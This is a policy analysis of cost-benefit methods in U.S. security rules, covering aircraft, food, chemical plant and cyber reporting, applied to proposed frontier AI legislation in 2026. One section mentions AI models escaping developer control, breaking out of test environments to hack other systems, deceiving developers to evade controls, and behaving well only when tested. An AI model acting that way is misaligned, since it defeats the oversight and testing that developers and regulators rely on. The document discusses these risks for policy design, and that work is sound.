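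TSA published a break-even analysis, which its 2018 notice describes as a trade-off between the costs and benefits of the whole program. TSA put the cost at more than $1 billion over ten years. If the program cost exactly $100 million a year and an attack with a large business jet did an assumed $5 billion of damage, the program would break even by preventing one such attack every 50 years. If an attack with a light plane did $100 million of damage, the program would have to prevent one every year. A single figure for the whole program lets the benefits of covering heavy planes justify the rules for light ones, so the weight limit needed its own incremental comparison.

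Owners and pilots made the same point without calculations. The NBAA (2008), the trade association for business aviation, offered to work with TSA on security but objected that a "large aircraft" program would reach very small planes owned by individuals and small companies. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which had pressed DHS over the chemical rule, also filed comments. TSA received more than 7,000 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal in 2018 without issuing a final rule.

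Organized opposition best explains TSA's retreat. TSA had its break-even analysis before it published the proposal and went ahead anyway, so the analysis cannot account for the retreat, and Congress passed no law to block the rule. The change of president in January 2009 may have contributed, since TSA's new leaders had less reason to defend a plan they had not written. But an administration that liked the plan could have raised the weight limit and tried again, and none did in nearly ten years.

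### Food factories and the sales cutoff

A 2011 food safety law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to protect food against deliberate contamination. FDA proposed a rule in December 2013 and published the final version, *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, on May 27, 2016. Each covered factory must write a food defense plan. Staff go through production step by step to find the points where someone could do serious harm, such as an open mixing tank. They choose a protective measure for each point and then check that the measures work.

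FDA chose which businesses to cover mainly by size. Its impact analysis, *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, says that registered facilities must write a plan if they belong to businesses with more than $10 million in annual sales. FDA also exempted small farms that process certain foods in low-risk ways. It estimated that the rule would cost roughly $280 million to $490 million a year. Assuming a mass poisoning would do $10 billion of damage, the rule would break even if it prevented one every 20 to 36 years.

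An invented example shows why a sales cutoff can make sense. Suppose a plan costs any factory $30,000 a year. A poisoned batch does $1 billion of damage if it comes from a large factory and $10 million if it comes from a small one, which reaches far fewer people. The plan is worth its cost at the large factory if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack there by at least 1 in 33,000 or so. At the small factory, it would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 333. A cutoff can therefore remove most of the cost while keeping most of the protection, unless attackers turn to the exempt factories, where an attack would still reach fewer people.

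The comparison does not appear to have changed the cutoff, which was already $10 million in FDA's 2013 proposal. Comments led FDA to give factories more freedom in how they assessed weak points and checked their measures. FDA had little time to rethink who should be covered, because it had settled an advocacy group's lawsuit over missed deadlines by agreeing to finish the rule by the end of May 2016. FDA may have used its analysis to choose $10 million before it published the proposal, but the unchanged figure does not show whether it did.

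Congress required a rule, and FDA decided its scope early. The Mercatus Center gave FDA's 2013 analysis 3 points out of 5 for its treatment of alternatives, one more than it gave TSA's scanner analysis. GAO confirmed that FDA had followed the required procedures, the same limited check it made of the chemical rule.

### Who must report a cyberattack?

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, after attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line. The law requires covered organizations to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to decide which organizations in critical industries, such as energy, health care and finance, the rule would cover.

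Under CISA's April 2024 proposal, an organization in one of these industries would have to report if it exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its line of work, or if it met a test specific to its industry, whatever its size. CISA expected about 316,000 organizations to be covered and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over eleven years. Industry would pay a little over half of that, an average of about $400 a year for each organization. The cost would vary widely, since many would only have to find out whether the rule applied to them, while a few would write several reports.

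CISA's size test has the largest effect on how many organizations the rule covers. Using only the industry tests would remove most of the 316,000. Covering every organization in these industries, whatever its size, would raise the number into the millions. The cost would not change in proportion, because the government would have to build and staff a system to receive reports under any of these options.

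The benefit of incident reports is harder to compare than that of a fence or a scanner. A report can help other possible victims if CISA warns them in time, but it does not stop the attack it describes. A small firm's report may be the first sign of a wider campaign, or it may repeat what CISA has already learned from larger firms. The whole proposal would break even if the warnings prevented about $236 million in losses a year. To choose the size test, CISA would need to know how much of that prevention depends on reports from organizations near the cutoff. Its experience with voluntary reports could provide some evidence.

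Many commenters wanted CISA's incident reporting rule to cover fewer organizations, demand less of them and fit better with the reports they already owe other agencies (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). CISA missed the October 2025 deadline that Congress had set for the final rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a DHS shutdown. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

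The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. The usual 90-day review would end in late December. Until CISA publishes the rule, nobody outside the government can say whether the size test has changed. If it has, the commenters probably deserve much of the credit, because their requests are the clearest pressure on record. CISA could show otherwise by publishing the cost of each size test and an estimate of how many reports would be lost under it.

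### Were the decisions already made?

These cases lend support to the economists who thought TSA's scanner analysis read like an attempt to justify a prior decision. Nobody can trace a change in coverage in either the private aircraft proposal or the food rule to the published comparison. In the port reader rule, the final table compared the chosen option with five that were as broad or broader, which made it look modest by comparison.

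The published analyses may also make the skeptics' case look stronger than it is. An agency that drops a weak option early usually has no reason to publish what it would have cost, so the comparisons that worked best are the least likely to be published. The Coast Guard's rejection of Group B is on record only because the agency had raised the idea publicly in 2009 and estimated its cost again in 2016. The Mercatus Center scored TSA's private aircraft analysis under three headings, including whether the agency had used the analysis, but outside reviewers can judge that only from what an agency publishes.

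A comparison can also affect a rule after the agency has decided, by giving opponents something specific to attack. The Coast Guard's table showed the chemical industry how many sites the rule covered and what each type would pay. Congress responded by asking for a better assessment of the card program and delaying the readers, but it left the underlying requirement in the law. The delay gave the Coast Guard time to commission the study of individual sites that it had lacked in 2016, though most of the ports it had considered most dangerous went without readers in the meantime.

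## What would a frontier AI analysis look like if it followed these precedents?

Different agencies wrote the chemical plant, body scanner, select agent and reactor rules under different laws, but the four sets of analyses look much alike.

| Rule | Who set the options | Choices made before the analysis | Form of the benefits | Options with a published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, 2007 | Mostly Congress, after DHS asked for performance standards | Form of the rule, exempt sites, ban on requiring particular measures | Words | One, at three site counts |
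| Body scanners, 2013 and 2016 | TSA | TSA was already using the machines | Words, then break-even for two options | One of four, then two of five |
| Select agents, 2002 to 2012 | Congress and the president; HHS and APHIS chose most agents | Registration and background checks, later the tiers | Words, with the cost of the 2001 letters as an example | One in 2002 and 2005, no total in the 2012 summaries |
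| Reactor security, 2009 | NRC | Emergency orders, already in force | Words | One, measured against the orders |

In each case, somebody had made the most expensive decision before the analysts started. The analysts then estimated what the chosen rule would cost compared with not having it. That comparison can't show whether a looser or stricter rule would have been better.

TSA and the Coast Guard were exceptions. TSA compared its scanners with checkpoints as they were before it bought any, so its figure covered the whole program. The Coast Guard went furthest. It published a cost and a break-even rate for six versions of its port card reader rule, and dropped about three-quarters of the sites it had first suggested. It could do this because Congress had left open which ports needed readers, and a list of ports is easy to lengthen or shorten. If Congress lets an agency decide which AI developers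 to cover, the agency could vary a spending or computing threshold in the same way.

### Federal AI policy in December 2026

No federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed on December 4, 2026. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump specified that nothing in its section on new models authorized mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice anyway. It cites a series of steps, including a Commerce Department action on June 12, taken since Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unusual cybersecurity abilities.

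Officially, the administration relies on voluntary pledges. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the White House added dates (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of the pledges sets a date for the auditors to finish.

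Congress has several AI bills and drafts. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they consider serious. Stan (2026) describes a separate Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

| Proposal | Stage | Main duties | Power to block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committees | Safety frameworks, audits, outside verifiers for the largest developers | Temporary emergency orders | Would give way on the same subjects |
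| FRONTIER Act, revised | Released by its sponsor | Similar, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Would stand |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal standards, government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Would stand |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Federal approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval | Would stand |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September | Duty of care | Yes | Would give way |

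The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three serious bills with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, a power that could stop fully automated AI research. Another House bill, from Ted Lieu of California, would let DHS order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

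Developers have made proposals too. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models should have to pass technical testing, as airplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic then sent lawmakers a draft bill. It would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. It would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

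### The 2024 reporting proposal

The closest thing to a federal analysis of a frontier AI rule fills part of a few pages in the Federal Register (2024). On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly runs export controls, proposed that AI developers report to it every quarter. A company would have to notify the Bureau if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations or was acquiring a computing cluster above a set capacity. The Bureau would then send questions about the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find dangerous flaws). The company would have 30 days to answer.

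The Bureau estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on this. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so if there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours. It published no dollar figure, but at an assumed $150 an hour, the total is $750,000 a year. The Bureau classed the proposal as significant under the 1993 order, but the threshold for a full analysis of alternatives was then $200 million. The total would have reached that only if an hour of paperwork cost $40,000.

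The estimate leaves out the cost of a leak. The Bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The Bureau didn't have to estimate the cost of red-teaming, because companies would have reported only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

The Bureau described the benefits in words. Military suppliers were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and how well companies protected them from theft. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to make weapons. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a rule costing $750,000 a year would break even by preventing one disaster about every 133,000 years, so a break-even test would have been easy to pass and would have meant little. A quarterly report prevents a disaster only if an official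 reads it, sees the danger and has the power to act, and the Bureau did not estimate how often that would happen.

The Bureau also did not estimate the cost of any other version of the rule. It invited comments on the quarterly schedule and the thresholds, and allowed 30 days for them. It could easily have priced yearly reports, or a threshold of 10^25 operations, which would have required only a count of the additional companies. President Biden's order of October 2023 had already dictated most of what companies must report and set the initial thresholds. The Bureau had also sent companies a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, eight months before it proposed the rule. The proposal therefore has much the same history as the four larger cases, though its cost is a tiny fraction of theirs.

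AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the Bureau's rule as unfinished, based on a November 2024 copy. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since. The rule's legal basis was weaker than a statute in that a new president could remove the reason for the rule in a day.

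### A baseline that keeps moving

A federal analyst working in 2027 would begin with what developers would do without a federal rule, including what state law already requires. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover similar ground. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that state bills demanding much more have failed and that the bills that became law mostly mirror industry practice. A federal rule with the same contents would therefore have low costs and low benefits.

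Analysts have been better at subtracting existing practice from costs than from benefits. Suppose that mandatory testing would cost $400 million a year and that developers already spend $300 million of it voluntarily. The rule then costs $100 million, and the analyst can credit it only with the benefits of the additional testing. When CISA revised the chemical plant figures in 2020, it subtracted existing practice from the costs but not from the benefits.

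The September pledges complicate this because a company can drop them. A rule that made existing tests compulsory would cost little, and it would stop a developer from cutting its tests when a rival was about to release a better model. The size of that benefit depends on how likely developers are to cut tests without the rule. The analyst has some evidence about this, because outsiders can check whether the companies met their December and January dates.

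If the Center for American Progress is right about licensing in practice, the choice of baseline matters even more. An analyst who assumed that the administration's informal controls would continue could present the MONITOR Act's licensing system as almost free, since developers would already be waiting for approval. An analyst who started from the official position that no license is necessary would attribute the whole cost of delay to the same system. The NRC's emergency orders had a similar effect on the estimated cost of its 2009 rule. OMB's advice to use more than one baseline when the choice matters would apply here.

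Whether a federal law overrides state law also affects the result. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under a law like that, the analyst could count the end of duplicate state requirements as a saving, but would have to subtract any protection that the state laws gave and the federal rule did not. If stronger state laws stand, developers would have to meet both sets of rules, and the analyst would count only what the federal rule adds.

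State law will probably change while the federal agency writes its rule. On November 18, 2026, California's governor published recommendations for state baseline safety standards, according to the blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If California enacts them between the federal proposal and the final rule, some of the costs and benefits in the proposal would move into the analysis's baseline.

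### Options close to the statute

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the clearest idea of what an agency might have to analyze, because Rep. Lori Trahan's office explained it clause by clause in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules, and developers' duties would depend on their size.

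| Tier | Who belongs | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Public safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

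Congress would thus have decided the form of the rule, the tiers and the main duties, much as it did for chemical plants. Commerce would decide what a safety framework must contain, who may act as a verifier, and how much a developer can change a model before it counts as new. Commerce could also raise the thresholds, but the summary does not include a power to lower them. An analyst could therefore compare the statutory coverage with narrower coverage. Broader coverage would be outside the agency's power, but under Circular A-4 the agency should still identify that constraint and estimate its cost.

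The schedule resembles the chemical rule's too. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for three rules. Two OIRA reviews at the usual 90 days each, with a 60-day comment period between them, would take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule. DHS also had six months, but Congress allowed it to skip the proposal, whereas Trahan's office describes rules with prior notice and comment. Commerce would have to get faster reviews, shorten the comment period or miss the deadline. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's other work, which includes licensing the verifiers, processing their assessments and setting up a confidential channel for incident reports. A new office with that workload is unlikely to analyze many options.

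The agency would most likely publish three alternatives: current practice made compulsory, its preferred version of the statutory duties, and something stricter that it intends to reject. The list would omit measures to limit the harm from an attack, which no rule on developers could require. Anthropic's (2026) framework for governments pairs duties on developers with public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. If better disease surveillance and vaccine capacity would cut the loss from a $100 billion catastrophe by a fifth, and such a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year, they would be worth $200 million a year. Like safer chemicals in the 2007 rule, these investments may be a better alternative for some of the risk, but the regulator has no power to choose them.

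DHS and HHS estimated costs using model facilities, and Commerce could similarly use a few hypothetical companies, perhaps one for each tier. There are so few real developers that it could instead ask all of them for their costs. But each would know that a high estimate supports a lighter rule, and publishing an average for a tier of two or three companies would let each one work out roughly what its rivals spend. The published figures would therefore probably describe hypothetical companies even if Commerce had real numbers.

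Testing is the hardest duty to price. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods "that do not yet exist", including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits. Even for the chemical plant rule, which involved items with known prices such as fences, DHS overestimated the cost nearly sixfold, by CISA's later count.

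The FRONTIER Act would also leave part of the cost-benefit analysis to the verifiers, who would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would need an estimate of that risk for each model, the kind of estimate that security agencies have avoided giving for twenty years. If Commerce left the estimate out of its own analysis, it would struggle to tell the verifiers how to make one.

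### An invented break-even

The agency would then divide each option's cost by the loss from one disaster to find how far the option must cut the yearly chance of that disaster to break even. All the costs and losses in this example are invented. Each option includes the one above it, so developers who face mandatory testing also report.

| Option | Cost a year | Cut in yearly risk needed, $100 billion loss | Cut needed, $1 trillion loss | Added cost of this step | Added cut needed, $100 billion loss | Added cut needed, $1 trillion loss |
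|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $50 million | 0.05 points | 0.005 points | $50 million | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |
| Mandatory testing | $400 million | 0.4 points | 0.04 points | $350 million | 0.35 points | 0.035 points |
| Power to block | $3 billion | 3 points | 0.3 points | $2.6 billion | 2.6 points | 0.26 points |

The points are percentage points. If a disaster would cause a loss of $100 billion, reporting must prevent one every 2,000 years to break even, testing one every 250 years, and the power to block one every 33 years. If the yearly chance of such a disaster without the rule is below 3 percent, the power to block would cost more than it saves at this price, even if it removed the whole risk.

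An agency that followed TSA's example would publish the total for its preferred option and leave readers to judge whether that total was plausible. To choose among the options, it would also need to estimate what each one achieves. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, and that reporting would cut it by a tenth, testing by three-tenths, and the power to block by half.

| Option | Cut in yearly risk | Net benefit a year, $100 billion loss | Net benefit a year, $1 trillion loss |
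|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.1 points | $50 million | $950 million |
| Mandatory testing | 0.3 points | −$100 million | $2.6 billion |
| Power to block | 0.5 points | −$2.5 billion | $2 billion |

With a $100 billion loss, only reporting is worth its cost. With a $1 trillion loss, all three options are worth their cost, and testing is best. In that second case, an agency that compared the power to block only with doing nothing would find it easily justified, because it needs to cut risk by 0.3 percentage points to break even and cuts it by 0.5. But adding that power to testing needs to cut risk by a further 0.26 points and cuts it by only 0.2.

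Under these assumptions about risk and effectiveness, the best option depends only on the size of the loss. No rule is best below $50 billion, reporting from $50 billion to $175 billion, testing from $175 billion to $1.3 trillion, and the power to block above that. None of these losses is absurd for an unprecedented catastrophe, so an official who knew which option the agency wanted could find a defensible scenario to support it.

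Proposed laws would not settle how large a loss to assume. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both set a threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. If an analyst used $1 billion as the loss, reporting would have to prevent one disaster every 20 years to break even, and the power to block would have to prevent three a year. Some people fear that AI could kill everyone. Multiplying the 340 million people in the United States by the $9.1 million that TSA used for each life gives a loss of about $3 quadrillion. The power to block, at $3 billion a year, would then break even by cutting the yearly risk by one in a million. That calculation applies the value of a life far beyond the small individual risks from which economists derive it. It also makes the result depend on a probability that nobody can distinguish from zero.

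An agency could fix this by attaching a probability to each loss, as LaTourrette and Willis recommended for nuclear scenarios. A $1 trillion disaster with a 0.1 percent yearly chance has the same expected cost as a $100 billion disaster with a 1 percent chance, and at that cost reporting is again the only option worth its cost. The agency could ask a panel of experts for several pairs of loss and probability, then publish each option's net benefit under all of them. The experts would disagree widely, but readers could see which disagreements changed the choice. The strictest option, at $3 billion a year, would also exceed the $1 billion threshold above which OMB requires a formal analysis of uncertainty. Reporting, the cheapest option at $50 million, would be below even the $100 million threshold for a full analysis, so the agency could adopt it with less study than the other options.

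### Where AI differs from the precedents

Most of the security rules concerned deliberate attacks. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps someone build a weapon, but also a model that commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. The precedents fit the weapon case reasonably well. That includes their treatment of displacement, since someone refused by one model may turn to another, perhaps from a foreign developer the rule doesn't cover.

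Accidents are easier to study in some ways. Nobody chooses them to get around the rule, and small ones leave a record. Jacobs has pointed to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. If developers had to report every such incident, analysts could estimate how often minor failures occur and how often testing catches them beforehand, much as NRC staff could draw on the record of earthquakes when they studied spent fuel. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from minor failures would still take a large guess. The bill also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a critical safety incident. A model that behaves well only during testing would make the tests look more effective than they are. Mock attacks on reactors have a less serious version of this problem, because the guards know when one is coming.

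Delay matters more for AI than for the earlier rules. A passenger waits seconds at a scanner, and most chemical plants kept working while they wrote their security plans. Holding back a model costs its developer revenue and deprives users of its improvements over the last one. Suppose a new generation of models is worth $18 billion a year more to users than the old one (an invented figure). Each day of delay then costs about $49 million, and 60 days cost the $3 billion that the example assigns to the power to block. One 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would cost $2.2 billion, and a 90-day final order $4.4 billion. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next release by as long, it would cost $3 billion to $4.4 billion each time.

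The cost of a power to block therefore depends on how often the government uses it. Emergency orders might cost nothing for years, while a licensing system would delay every covered model by the length of its review. An analysis that gave "the power to block" a single cost would hide this difference. Delay can also improve safety by giving software makers time to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, or reduce it by postponing the model's use in finding those weaknesses. HHS left a similar cost, slower research, out of its estimate for the select agent rules.

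An average is of little use when there are only a few developers. In principle, DHS could be wrong about any one of 3,216 chemical plants and still get the total roughly right. But if one of six AI companies responds to a rule by moving its training abroad, or by spending ten times what the analyst expected, the total changes a great deal. However, an agency dealing with six companies can learn more about each than DHS knew about each plant. Under the SAFE AI Act, it would have evaluators working inside the companies, who could measure within a year or two what the rule cost and what it caught.

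The speed at which AI changes is the hardest difference to allow for. TSA took more than four and a half years on the scanner rule, and some ports may wait 23 years for card readers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If mandatory testing had a net benefit of $2.6 billion a year, as in the $1 trillion case, waiting 18 months would forgo $3.9 billion. An analysis could compare starting after six months with starting after 18. Developers would object that they cannot run tests nobody has designed, and the agency would have to estimate how much of the benefit would remain if early tests were crude.

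Ten-year estimates, which DHS and TSA both used, would be of little use for a rule on models that may be obsolete within a year. A three-year estimate and an expiry date, like the one Congress first gave the chemical program, would at least force a review. The thresholds will also become outdated. In 2024 the Commerce Department believed that nearly every model in use fell below its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same number. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary, who can only raise it, will have to ask Congress to cover them again.

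## Who could reject a frontier AI analysis, and on what grounds?

If the Commerce Department wrote a frontier AI analysis, OIRA could stop the rule before it took effect, a court could strike it down afterwards, and Congress could intervene at any point. Developers and critics cannot reject a rule, but they supply many of the arguments that these bodies use.

| Reviewer | Power over the rule | Usual grounds |
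|---|---|---|
| OIRA | Return the draft, or hold it until the agency changes it | Weak analysis, cost, conflict with the president's policy |
| Courts | Strike the rule down or send it back | Agency lacked authority, skipped a procedure or reasoned badly |
| Congress | Delay, cancel or rewrite it, or let the program expire | Any |
| Developers and critics | Comment, lobby, sue | Cost, coverage, too little protection |

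### The ten-for-one order

OIRA would review the rule first, and since January 2025 part of that review has counted only costs. Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes or issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal, and the savings must cover the new rule's cost. Starting with fiscal 2026, the OMB director also gives each agency a yearly limit on the net cost of its rules.

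OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) keeps the 1993 order's requirement that agencies show benefits justify costs, but it does not count benefits toward the limit. In the invented AI example, mandatory testing that costs $400 million a year would count the same as a useless rule with that cost. Agencies must add up costs over a rule's whole life at a 7 percent discount rate. The testing rule would need about $2.8 billion in offsetting savings if it lasted ten years, but just over $1 billion if it expired after three, so an expiry date makes a rule easier to fit under the limit.

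The White House exempted rules on national and homeland security, but OMB defined the exemption narrowly. The agency must show in its analysis that security is the rule's primary direct benefit. If the rule is binding, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip notice and comment, which the law allows only where that process would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

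An AI rule would probably fail the second condition. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's rules would go through prior notice and comment, and an agency cannot claim good cause where another statute requires notice. The rule might fail the first condition too. A model that helps someone build a weapon is a security problem, but one that escapes its developer's control is closer to an industrial accident. If the agency's own analysis attributed most of the expected loss to accidents, the rule would fail that condition.

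A statutory deadline is a more promising way around the order. If Congress sets an explicit date for a rule, OMB lets the agency issue it before finding the ten repeals, though the agency must find them as soon as practicable afterwards. The three FRONTIER Act rules with 180-day deadlines would qualify, but provisions that Congress left to the agency's discretion may not get the extra time.

OMB also answered part of the baseline question. When a rule carries out a new statute, the main analysis must compare the rule with the world before the statute, so the costs of what Congress required count as costs of the rule. The agency may add a second comparison that takes the statute as given, to evaluate its own choices. For an AI rule, the second comparison would be more useful because it would isolate the effects of choices such as what a safety framework must contain.

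Congress could not avoid OIRA review just by having an independent commission write the AI rule, because Executive Order 14215 ended those agencies' exemption. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave them until April 21 of that year to comply. OIRA also said it would interpret the "novel legal or policy issues" category in light of the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's principle that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Even a low-cost AI reporting rule would very likely fall into that category.

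### Benefits without numbers

On October 21, 2025, OIRA's acting administrator signed memorandum M-25-36, under which OIRA should review most deregulatory actions within 28 days instead of the usual 90, and repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful within 14. Agencies may also count some benefits of deregulation without quantifying them, including an increase in private freedom and the combined effect of many repeals. They still "should not eschew quantification when quantification is possible", according to the memo as quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*.

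Stawasz objects in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that agencies count the freedom benefit twice. A rule's original cost estimate already includes the choices that people and firms lost, so an agency counts the regained freedom when it treats those costs as savings from repeal. If repeal created an extra benefit, an agency could produce it by issuing a rule just to repeal it. He thinks courts should often reject repeals that rely on such benefits.

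Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst who co-wrote the 2009 study of security rules, makes a broader complaint in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). He says presidents' preferences almost always prevailed over conflicting analyses, but earlier presidents at least tried to respect the norm that analysis improves rules. In his view, the memo effectively tells OIRA to ignore analyses that show a repeal would be costly.

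In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) traces the change to a January 12 rule on combustion turbines. Under Biden, the agency had estimated that its rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Newsday.

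EPA argued that its old figures gave "a false sense of precision" and that it needed confidence in a benefit estimate before using it. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that not monetizing a health effect did not mean ignoring it. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* defends the earlier, peer-reviewed methods, which EPA had used for decades.

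If OIRA applied EPA's reasoning to AI, it would reject any benefit estimate. Researchers have studied the effects of fine particles on millions of people, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An agency could still describe the benefits in words, as M-25-36 allows when agencies deregulate. But if the costs are in dollars and the benefits only in words, the reviewer, who works for the president, can decide either way.

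### Do security rules get an easier test than health rules?

Critics complained long before 2025 that the White House applied its standards unevenly. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation, made this argument in *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test, Obama Administration Confirms* (2009). He pointed out that OMB's yearly reports to Congress left out nearly all DHS rules, on the ground that their benefits depended on "a hypothetical future terrorist attack". That year's draft report covered three DHS rules and gave no dollar benefits for two of them.

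Goodwin argued that health and environmental rules, like security rules, protect things people consider priceless, and that their benefits can be just as hard to forecast. He saw no principled way to distinguish the two groups, so he concluded that if cost-benefit analysis is wrong for security, agencies should not rely on it for health either. Katzen's complaint about officials who "wink and blink" at security rules suggests the opposite remedy of holding those rules to the full standard.

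Goodwin's comparison works well for climate change, his own example, because its worst outcomes are also uncertain and unprecedented. It works less well for air pollution, because researchers can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places but cannot do anything similar for attacks. An agency can therefore have a legitimate reason to put a dollar value on one benefit and not the other. That does not excuse the other gaps in the security analyses, since DHS could have estimated the cost of several versions of the chemical plant rule, and TSA the cost of trace tests, without forecasting attacks.

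A missing benefit figure can help or hurt a rule. After 2001, the White House treated the lack of one as a reason to be lenient with security rules, and rules went ahead. EPA's 2026 change has the opposite effect on air pollution rules, because dropping the figure leaves mostly costs measured in dollars and makes a strict rule look worse. A frontier AI rule could get either treatment, depending on whether the White House regards it as protection against attack or as a burden on industry.

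OIRA's handling of the chemical plant rule in 2007 is the best guide to how it would treat an AI rule that Congress had ordered by a fixed date. It let DHS issue that rule with a cost estimate for one program and the benefits described in words, and it would probably accept the same for AI reporting and testing. That prediction could easily be wrong, because the Secretary of Homeland Security had asked Congress for the chemical rule and the White House wanted it. In September 2026 David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump on AI, told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If the White House did not want an AI rule, OIRA could use the cost limit or the uncertain benefits to push Commerce toward the mildest version that the statute allows.

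### When can a court review the analysis?

Nobody can sue to enforce the 1993 order or the ten-for-one order, so a company that wants a judge to examine the analysis needs another legal basis. The most direct is a statute that makes cost relevant to the agency's decision.

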